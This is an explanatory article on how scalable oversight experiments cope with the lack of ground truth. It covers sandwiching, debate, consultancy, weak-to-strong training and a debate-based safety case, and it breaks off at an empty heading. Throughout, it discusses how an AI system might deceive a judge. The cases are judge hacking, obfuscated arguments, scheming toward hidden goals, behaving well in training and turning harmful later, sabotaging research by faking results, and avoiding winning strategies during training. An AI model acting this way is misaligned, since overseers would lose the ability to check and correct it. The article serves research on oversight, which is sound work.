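# Missing ground truth in scalable oversight experiments

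## Why an oversight experiment needs answers that its real use would lack

Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker supervisor, either a person or a less capable model, accurately judge or train a stronger AI system. These methods are needed because developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters cannot, the model learns to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

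*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. Suppose a company's AI agents do most of the research on whether its next model is safe. The agents run experiments and write a long argument that ends in a probability that the model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. A human reviewer reads the argument, and the company releases the model if the probability is high enough. The reviewer can check some steps, such as whether a script computed the right quantity. But the company cannot put the new model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Every experiment therefore measures a stand-in, such as honesty on a test, and someone has to judge how much it reveals.

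Someone also has to combine the evidence from different experiments. If ten experiments each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a scheming model, and those chances are independent, all ten will miss it one time in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may all miss it one time in ten. Wrongly assuming independence could therefore understate the risk by a factor of a billion, even if each experiment's own uncertainty is estimated correctly. Bowkis and colleagues add that training for human approval tends to leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. No available person can directly establish or check whether the finished assessment is correct, which makes its correctness a superhuman question.

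### The dilemma

To test a method for helping the reviewer, an experimenter has to compare the reviewer's verdicts with the correct answers. A reviewer who already had those answers would not need the method, but without them nobody can score the verdicts. Asking whether the reviewer feels more confident, or whether several reviewers agree, does not help much, because a persuasive wrong argument would also produce confidence and agreement.

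Researchers get around this by picking a question with a known answer, keeping the answer from the supervisor, and using it afterwards to score the result. The answer they treat as correct is called the ground truth, and a question used in place of a superhuman one is called a proxy task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that ground truth will not exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, and that they nonetheless use it in their experiments for scientific purposes.

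Somebody can already answer a proxy task, so it lacks the feature that makes superhuman questions hard to oversee. Researchers may also use known answers long before they compute the final score. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against ground truth many times while improving them, and held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks until later as a precaution. A company with a real superhuman question would have to choose the right version of a method without ever seeing a score.

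### How the main methods work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that AI systems argue against each other before a judge, a weaker person or model that decides which answer is right. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers can train a system by having it play against itself. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are asked where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without having thought of passports beforehand. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go who cannot rate a champion's move can still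 count the score after two equally strong players have finished the game. After training, developers can drop the debate and use the system's opening answer. Most experiments use a simpler form that assigns each debater one of two candidate answers, one of which is correct.

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. One baseline is the same judge's accuracy when answering alone. Another is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person hears from one knowledgeable source that may be misleading them, with no opponent to point this out. The even split prevents the judge from scoring well just by trusting the adviser. A real adviser would normally pick its own answer, and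 might be right much more than half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also studies open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. That version is closer to ordinary use, and it lets researchers look separately at the cases where the adviser chose a wrong answer itself and may persuade the judge to accept it.

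Sandwiching is a way to test any oversight method, such as debate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) developed it from an earlier proposal. The name refers to the model's position between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. For example, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a model that has absorbed a great deal of medical research, along with plenty of outdated and mistaken material. They may question the model or retrain it, but they may not consult a doctor or a medical textbook. They stop when they are convinced that its advice is sound, and doctors then compare the result with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts stopped too soon, the researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment. They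 hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that the doctors are no longer needed.

Weak-to-strong training instead leaves the supervisor's judgement as poor as it was. Burns and colleagues have in mind a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety. In their experiments, a small model takes the human's place. They first train the small model on ground truth and have it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then train a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on ground truth to see how well it could have done. A method's performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the small model's performance and this ceiling that the method closes. The large model could learn to reproduce the small one's mistakes, but it may do better if it already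 has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, because even flawed labels may then be enough to indicate which task it should perform.

### What an experimenter has to imitate

To make a proxy task resemble a superhuman question, an experimenter has to supply an answer key, a gap in ability between judge and system, and a system that may try to mislead the judge. One of these can be realistic while another is crude, so two studies that both report "judge accuracy" may have tested different things.

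The answer key usually comes from an existing test set. Kenton and colleagues took questions from nine tasks in reading, mathematics, logic and other subjects, and reduced those with several options to the correct answer and one wrong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead wrote their own pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Even sandwiching studies often use preset labels in place of live experts. This is much cheaper, though Bowman and colleagues concede that without experts it is harder to know how well the model could have done under the best supervision.

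Researchers have created the gap in several ways. In a hidden-text design, the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories, so that general knowledge would be almost no help, and showed the judge only arguments and short verified quotations. Bowman and colleagues let their participants open the story but gave them five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Other experiments give everyone the same information and rely on a difference in skill. Carro and colleagues, for instance, recruited people from outside the relevant fields and chose AI judges that rank below the debater on standard benchmarks. All of these methods are limited to questions that someone can already answer, because someone has to write the answer key.

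The misleading system is the hardest of the three to supply. Developers have mostly trained current models to be honest, so experimenters generally tell a debater or consultant to defend the wrong answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed having people play the AI's part where models were not yet good enough, and Michael and colleagues did so with competitive debaters from New York University. A person or model told to defend a wrong answer may still behave differently from a system that has learned, over many rounds of training, how to mislead a particular judge. Such a system could use judge hacking, which is winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It could also use an obfuscated argument, which is a wrong argument with so many steps that even an honest opponent cannot find the flaw.

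| Research family | Answer key | Gap in ability | Misleading system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate and consultancy, hidden text | Labels from a reading test | Judge cannot read the source | Speaker with an assigned wrong answer |
| Debate and consultancy, shared information | Exam questions, or true and false statements | Judge is a weaker model or a non-expert | Speaker with an assigned wrong answer |
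| Sandwiching | Experts' final verdict, or preset labels | Non-experts work without expert help, sometimes against the clock | Capable but unreliable model |
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels from existing datasets | Small model supervises a large one | None; the large model may copy the small one's errors |

### Unknown answers and missing standards

An answer key can be missing for two reasons. Sometimes a correct answer exists but nobody knows it yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of forecasts. Nobody can mark a prediction about a future sporting record today, but the outcome will eventually show whether it was right. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the result of a position under perfect play, even when no human can work it out. In other cases, people disagree about what would make an answer correct,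 so waiting does not help.

Legal decisions show both difficulties. Whether a suspect would commit another crime if released is a factual question, but a court that jails the suspect never finds out. People may also disagree about whether the decision was fair, even if they know all the facts.

Oversight experiments concern questions with factual answers. AISI explicitly assumes that the quality of a model's outputs is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it straight away. The safety assessment also fits this description, though a little less comfortably. Experts may disagree about how to weigh its evidence, but the next model either is pursuing a hidden goal or is not, and events might one day reveal which, possibly through terrible harm. Moral questions are different because *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects people and cultures to keep disagreeing about some of them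 even after full reflection, so an experimenter would have no agreed answers to hold back.

Researchers disagree about how much a good score on a proxy task reveals about superhuman questions. Some hold that questions with known answers can stand in for superhuman ones, provided that the supervisor does not know the answers and the gap in ability is realistic. Others base the case for debate on a theoretical argument about what the game rewards, and use experiments to test its assumptions, especially that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Sceptics reply that success on questions people can answer is weak evidence of success on questions nobody can, because the errors that matter on the latter may be ones that no human reviewer would recognise.

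## The view that questions with known answers can stand in for superhuman ones

Whether a question is superhuman depends on who is available to answer it, and researchers can control that in an experiment. A pharmacist can easily answer a question about how two drugs interact. But a patient who asks a chatbot the same question, with no pharmacist or reference book to consult, cannot check the reply, just as a scientist could not check a future system's answer to something nobody understands. Both have to decide whether to trust a source that knows more than they do. On this view, researchers can study the scientist's problem today by withholding the pharmacist's answer until the patient has decided.

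Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a research programme along these lines in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues took the idea of sandwiching from it. Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 had picked up more information about illness than most internet forum users have, but when someone asked it for advice, it tended to continue the text as a random forum user might. Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform a particular group of people at a particular task, and proposed that researchers practise making such models as useful as possible to those people. The proposal excluded games such as Go, where winning and losing already provide a training signal, and focused on advice, translation, programming and other work that no simple formula can score.

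Much of the case is practical. Anyone who supervises AI systems through human judgement has to choose the judges, train them, word the questions and decide how to combine several people's verdicts. Cotra expected such details to affect whether a method works, and people mostly learn them by trying. Mistakes also do little harm at this stage, because if a novice approves bad medical advice in an experiment, a doctor finds the error afterwards and no patient is affected. A method that fails on questions with known answers is unlikely to work on harder ones, so researchers can drop it early.

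Extending results from questions that experts can answer to questions that they cannot requires a further argument. Suppose a method lets beginners supervise a model as well as experts do, works in several fields and for people with different amounts of training, and doesn't draw on expert knowledge. Cotra saw no particular reason for such a method to break down when the model goes from slightly worse than the best human to slightly better. The beginners had no access to the experts, so nothing changes for them when the model overtakes the experts, but the researchers lose their way of scoring the result.

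This argument covers questions only slightly beyond what experts can answer, and it assumes that the model won't start behaving differently once nobody can catch it out. Cotra conceded that the programme might not deal with a model that behaves well during training and turns harmful later, but hoped that milder cases would appear first, while researchers could still study them safely.

### Who may see what

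One of Cotra's examples was translation between English and French. In a sandwiching experiment on this task, the non-experts read only English and the experts read both languages. The model has seen a great deal of French and can translate well, but does not do so reliably when simply asked. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a moderate intervention, such as further training on some good examples, would make it perform well, and misaligned if it is capable but performs poorly when just given the task. A model that knows no French would be useless for this experiment, because even good supervision could not bring out an ability it lacks.

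The non-experts work with the model first. They might ask it to translate a passage into French and back, compare several versions, ask why it chose a certain word, or retrain it on the translations they find most convincing. As with the medical advice, they get no expert help or feedback until they have decided that the model is good enough.

If a French speaker corrected even a few translations during the experiment, the non-experts could train the model on those corrections. A good final result would then show that expert supervision works, which was already known. Early feedback would also spare the non-experts the hardest part of their job, recognising when a method has become reliable enough to use.

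Expert knowledge still shapes the method to some extent, because the researchers revise it after each verdict from the experts. A method that took ten rounds to get right on French has had expert help with French. The fairest test is therefore the first use of the method on a task nobody has tuned it for.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from Anthropic. Participants could talk to the assistant but could not retrain it or look inside it, and existing answer keys replaced live experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading a story in full.

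Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each test. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, choosing among four options and stating how confident they were. They could question the assistant however they liked, and could clear the conversation to see whether it would give the same reply again. After each question they saw the correct answer. This broke the rule against feedback, but Bowman and colleagues wanted participants to learn which strategies worked. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so participants do not seem to have learned much from the feedback.

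Without help, one person in each group did far better than the rest, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues left both out because they beat the model's best result, and sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining four people in each group. The combined vote gives more weight to more confident people. For the model's best result, the researchers had it reason through each question 20 times and used a second model to pick the most promising attempt.

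| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, individual average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, individual average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (MMLU) or untimed readers (QuALITY), published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

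People working with the model beat the model's best result by about ten points on both tests, and beat their own unaided average by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. They also became more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Without an answer key, supervisors could not have told which of these answers were wrong.

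The accuracies are out of date, since the assistant was far weaker than the models of 2026. But researchers still use the design, and they still disagree about where the gain came from. Bowman and colleagues cited participants' written accounts of their methods. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for inconsistencies. Others learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic. If this kind of cross-examination produced the ten-point gain, the participants were doing a simple form of oversight.

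### Answering or deferring

Three years later, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) went back to the transcripts in *Confirmation bias* and found that longer conversations on MMLU were associated with worse answers. Participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each extra message was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of a correct answer, and participants did significantly worse when they took more than one turn. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that participants did best when they never consulted the model. Bowman's team had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model, and the difference was larger, with an average of 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

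Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may come from people answering the questions they know and otherwise going along with the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and gets 95% of those right, for 38 correct answers. The person hands the other 60 to a model that is right 66% of the time, which adds 39.6. The pair scores 77.6%, close to what Bowman's participants achieved, without either evaluating the other's answers. The same person would score 53% working alone and guessing among four options on the other 60.

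The pair beats the model only on the questions that the person answers. Its lead is the share of questions that the person knows, multiplied by the difference between the person's accuracy and the model's on those questions. In the example this is 40% of 29 points, or 11.6 points. If the model improves to 95%, the lead disappears, because the person is no more accurate than the model on those questions. If the model reaches 98%, the pair scores 96.8%, which is lower than the model alone. A method that relied on this rule would work in an experiment with a weak model but fail with the strong models that people would need it for.

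The transcripts do not prove that participants followed the rule. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so someone who cross-examined the model skilfully could produce the same pattern. But following the rule is enough to produce a gain of this size, so the MMLU scores alone cannot show that anyone did more than defer.

This does not explain the gain on QuALITY. Participants had no time to read the story, so they had few answers of their own, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant link there between the length of a conversation and its result. Several participants described asking the model for a quotation and then looking for it in the story. They could check the model's claims this way only because they had the story in front of them.

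Dividing the work between people and a model can still be sensible. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and was right on 87.7%, against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least certain, people scored 71.3% and the system 60.5%. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. As before, the gain is the share of sentences people took, about 15%, multiplied by their 10.8-point advantage on them, or 1.6 points overall.

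Jain and colleagues then gave the raters search results and quotations that the system had found, without its verdict, and the total rose to 91.3%. This second gain is better evidence of oversight, because the raters used the system's evidence to reach their own conclusions. But as the raters gained practice, the same help stopped improving their accuracy. The correct labels also came from more careful human raters, so the experiment could not include sentences that no person could verify.

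### The defenders' reply

Defenders of sandwiching can answer that Bowman and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and never offered talking to a chatbot as a solution. They tested whether there were tasks on which careful people did badly alone but substantially better with a model's help, and found that there were. They also gave six reasons for not relying on the method with more capable systems. For example, participants had sometimes accepted false claims that the model made confidently, and the model's training data probably included many similar questions, since multiple-choice questions are common on the web.

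The reanalysis supports part of Cotra's case. Recchia and colleagues could look for a weakness in the method because every conversation came with a correct answer, and they found one before anybody had used the method for an important decision. In two experiments with specialised questions, they also found that two simple forms of help brought no overall benefit beyond consulting the model, but they caution that these results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

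This reply is a stronger defense of the experiment's design than of its result. The 2022 study showed that researchers can run such an experiment, but it measured success by whether the pair did better than each partner working alone. Two partners who know different things can pass that test without either supervising the other.

### What a better sandwich would need

Researchers should choose participants who do not know the answers, and check this by recording what each one thinks before the model replies. They could then calculate what the answer-or-defer rule would have scored and see whether the participants beat it. Bowman's data do not allow this comparison, because participants answered different questions with and without the model. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for, as a baseline. They also recommend testing whether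 a method still works as the questions get harder and the models get stronger.

Experiments should report accuracy separately for the questions that the model gets wrong, since those are the only ones on which a supervisor can correct it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Without help, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time. When the model divided the task into parts and suggested answers that people could edit, accuracy rose to 64.5%. But on the questions that the model answered wrongly by itself, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With another form of help, in which the model offered three possible answers with reasons, accuracy on such questions fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.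 Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the help. Still, the first method would count as an improvement if judged only by overall accuracy, although people who used it corrected fewer of the model's mistakes.

The same study casts doubt on the worked example's assumption that people know which questions they can answer correctly. On 12.7% of the questions, the unaided groups were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew whom to believe could have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. Shi and colleagues tested many rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on how confident each side was, in 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever side was better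 on its own.

A better sandwiching experiment would also withhold the correct answers until the end. Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants practise on a different task, so that they could learn to use the model without learning how well their methods worked on the real task. With live experts, the questions would not need a fixed list of options. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a version in which a user with little knowledge of software development asks a model for a product requirements document, a detailed account of what a program should do. The user has a goal but cannot spell it out completely or check the result, and an expert evaluates the document. Multiple-choice questions leave out this difficulty because participants know exactly what they have to decide.

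Suitable tasks are becoming harder to find. Shi and colleagues wanted questions with answer keys that were at least 90% accurate and on which a model scored below 70%. They considered more than forty existing tests and kept eight. A common reason for rejection was that models already answered nearly every question correctly. A sandwiching experiment needs experts who are clearly better than the model, and such experts exist in fewer fields as models improve.

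Cotra suggested a test for when no such experts remain. Researchers could give the same assistance to ordinary people and to the best specialists, let each group train a model, and see whether the two models behave alike. If they did, the method would not depend on what its users already knew. But the models could also behave alike because the assistant had misled both groups in the same way.

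## The view that debate rests on theory and experiments test its assumptions

Some researchers want a reason to trust an oversight method before anyone trains a system too capable to check, and they doubt that the method's record on known questions is enough. This doubt led to the founding of Sequent, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 and soon renamed itself Resolution. Its founders, who include Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, think the experiments under way at AI companies are unlikely to give confidence in advance. They plan to combine theory with experiments of their own.

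Suppose someone proves that debate training rewards a debater most for telling the truth. A system that has learned to debate well should then be mostly truthful, even on questions whose answers nobody can check. The proof will depend on premises about the judge, the debaters and the training, which experiments can test one at a time. On this view, an experimenter needs known answers to test a premise, but does not have to imitate the superhuman question well.

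### One branch of a large tree

Irving and colleagues built debate on a single claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. They said only experiments could establish whether the claim holds in a given setting, but they also gave a mathematical reason to think a weak judge might be enough. Their reasoning resembles that behind interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover that it does not trust.

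One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but cannot count that far. Alice also has to say how many of the primes lie below 500,000, which fixes how many lie above. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these two figures is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, she and Bob disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

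The full argument for the answer is a tree of claims with a million numbers at the ends of its branches, and the debate follows one branch. Irving and colleagues observe that most long arguments are long because they cover many branches, so a debate about one branch can be short. But Bob has to know which branch to follow. If he had challenged the half that Alice counted correctly, every later figure would have been correct and she would have won.

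The general result assumes a judge H whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question q. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If Alice may propose a solution x for H to check, the class becomes NP. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when she has an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y he chooses, and this covers further problems. When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a judge with which perfect play gives the right answer. They called this an analogy because the proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm and gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

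### Debating over pixels

Their first experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters saw the whole image. The judge, a small neural network already trained on labelled digits, saw only the pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that gave a false impression. The researchers used a search program to choose each move after simulating 10,000 continuations, rather than training the debaters.

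| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar tried all nine wrong digits and won the image if any succeeded. Much of the improvement came from making the liar commit in advance, which added 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. Most successful lies were eights and nines. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an eight would have had a line.

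The result supports the claim about lying in a game where all the evidence is genuine and no argument has more than a few steps. It could not show what happens when a liar makes the argument too large to search.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to block them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know what had happened later in the debate. They did not find a rule change that fixed the problem of obfuscated arguments.

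A simplified case uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges that are about equally likely to contain one, and claims that each range is empty. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. Both debaters have run the quick test, so they know that one claim is false, but not which one. If Bob picks a range at random, he will probably pick an empty one. Even if he picks the range that contains the factor, Alice divides it into ten more, and he has to guess again. The single candidate that the judge finally checks is almost certainly not a factor, so Alice appears to have been right.

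Bob could instead present a proof that the quick test works. Alice can then reply, as he did, that some step must be wrong although she cannot say which. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, and so will almost every step in Alice's argument. A judge who sees one branch of each has little evidence to tell them apart.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, since factoring is plainly much harder than checking a proof. They saw no such warning sign in their physics problems. They wrote out two honest arguments, and each contained around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim for the honest side to win. They also described a way to build a dishonest argument for almost any answer. The debater repeatedly adds a substantial claim that would probably be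 true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Some of these claims will be false and will help support the wrong answer, but the debater does not know which.

These experiments tested an assumption of the theory, which is their purpose on this view. The 2018 proof assumed that Bob had unlimited computing power, which would have let him factor the number himself. Watching people debate showed how much the proof depended on that assumption.

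### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people can check. For example, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a single branch but changes what Bob has to do.

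In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each possible answer. Alice earns a small reward if an answer drawn at random from Bob's probabilities matches hers. She then breaks her answer into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those too. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the error. In each round the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with his new estimates for its parts, and in the last round it compares his estimate with a human judgement.

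In the factoring case, Bob assigns a probability of zero to the number being prime and 90% to each of the ten ranges being empty. These figures are consistent because he believes exactly one range is not empty. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and the judge can immediately check whether the range is empty. She gains 0.1 if it is empty and loses 0.9 if it is not. Since she cannot tell the ranges apart, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or zero. Bob wins without finding the flaw, as long as Alice knows no more than he does about where it is.

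Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a Bob of this kind exists for any strategy Alice might use, and that he needs only moderately more computing power than she does if each claim has few parts. Their proof constructs his estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which nobody could do for a superhuman question. The proof shows that a good estimator of manageable size exists, but not that training would find it.

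Suppose an honest Alice makes an argument with ten steps, all of them correct and necessary. Bob can again give 90% to each step and zero to the conclusion. He is only ten percentage points off on any step, so Alice gains little by catching him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For ten necessary steps, ρ is 10. Now suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies do so has a ρ of only 4, however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable ones would have to fail before the majority disappeared.

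This number also affects how much training is needed. With d rounds, an honest Alice can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d. Ignoring constants, five rounds would require about a thousand debates when ρ is 4 and a hundred thousand when it is 10.

The guarantee for honest answers requires that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has at least one stable way to divide up the question. Without a stable division, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol becomes less useful but does not reward lies. Many mathematical proofs have no stable division because one bad step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such claims to proof-checking software. They also assume that human judgements in the last round are correct and that Bob has access to the same knowledge as Alice,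 as he would if both were copies of one model.

In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes admired the formal work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are, and Irving agreed. Barnes later added that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. Stability excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, and the honest physics arguments were mostly of that kind. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and they give a new definition and proof.

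### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The developer has to defend four claims:

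1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only in a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the company uses the agent, because training continues.
4. So few errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Ground truth is missing for the second claim. Since nobody can mark the agent's answers, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure they call M, in which human judges decide every branch of a tree containing every possible argument and counterargument. M would take far too much work to run on a real question. But if M would reach the truth, and debate gives nearly the same results as M, then debate is nearly always right too. The developer can try to prove that debate matches M, and can study whether people answer M's small questions correctly.

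Buhl and colleagues propose the support listed in the second column below. The third column gives what experiments with answer keys could add.

| Premise | Proposed support | What known answers could test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not avoided winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | Methods that researchers have yet to develop | Little, since a correct answer does not reveal a strategy the agent never tried |
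| Debate gives nearly the same results as M | A proof | Whether obfuscated arguments defeat honest debaters in practice |
| Arguing out every branch leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Only questions small enough to argue out in full |
| Small errors in the subclaims leave the conclusion unchanged | None yet | How often debaters can find stable arguments for answers known to be true |
| People make few systematic errors on the final questions | Trial debates | People's accuracy in fields such as mathematics |
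| A model that stands in for human judges copies them accurately | Tests of whether the model is able to deceive | Nothing further, since researchers can compare it with people's own verdicts |
| Errors stay rare in use and cannot add up to serious harm | Continued training, and analysis of possible attacks | Error rates on tasks that someone can check |

Experiments with known answers test the premise about people more directly than the others, and Buhl and colleagues expect this premise to be among the hardest to satisfy. They warn that accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to fields where nobody can verify the answers. In those fields, researchers can look for biases they know about but may miss others. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques.

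### How many human errors to allow for

Random mistakes by judges tend to cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones do not. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposed a weaker premise than perfect judgement, which is that people may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. To allow for this, Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. If ε is 1%, he can overwrite 100 answers out of every 10,000. Alice then wins only if her argument still holds under whichever errors Bob assumes.

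The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on the set of questions. Irving distinguishes the questions people ordinarily meet from the questions on which trained debates end. People might be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, while skilled debaters steer nearly every debate into that 1%. The judge would then be wrong most of the time, even though the 1% estimate was accurate for ordinary questions.

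Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, asked in a comment how anyone would choose ε when many questions have no ground truth to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that in some cases researchers can get better answers by paying for larger teams, more expertise and more time, then measure how often ordinary judges differ from them. This requires knowing which questions to sample, and it misses any error that the experts share. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much caution the system can exercise and still make progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

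Dai also worried that even a small allowance could be too generous to Bob. The answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob might be able to overwrite every relevant one.

### Experiments too weak to find the problem

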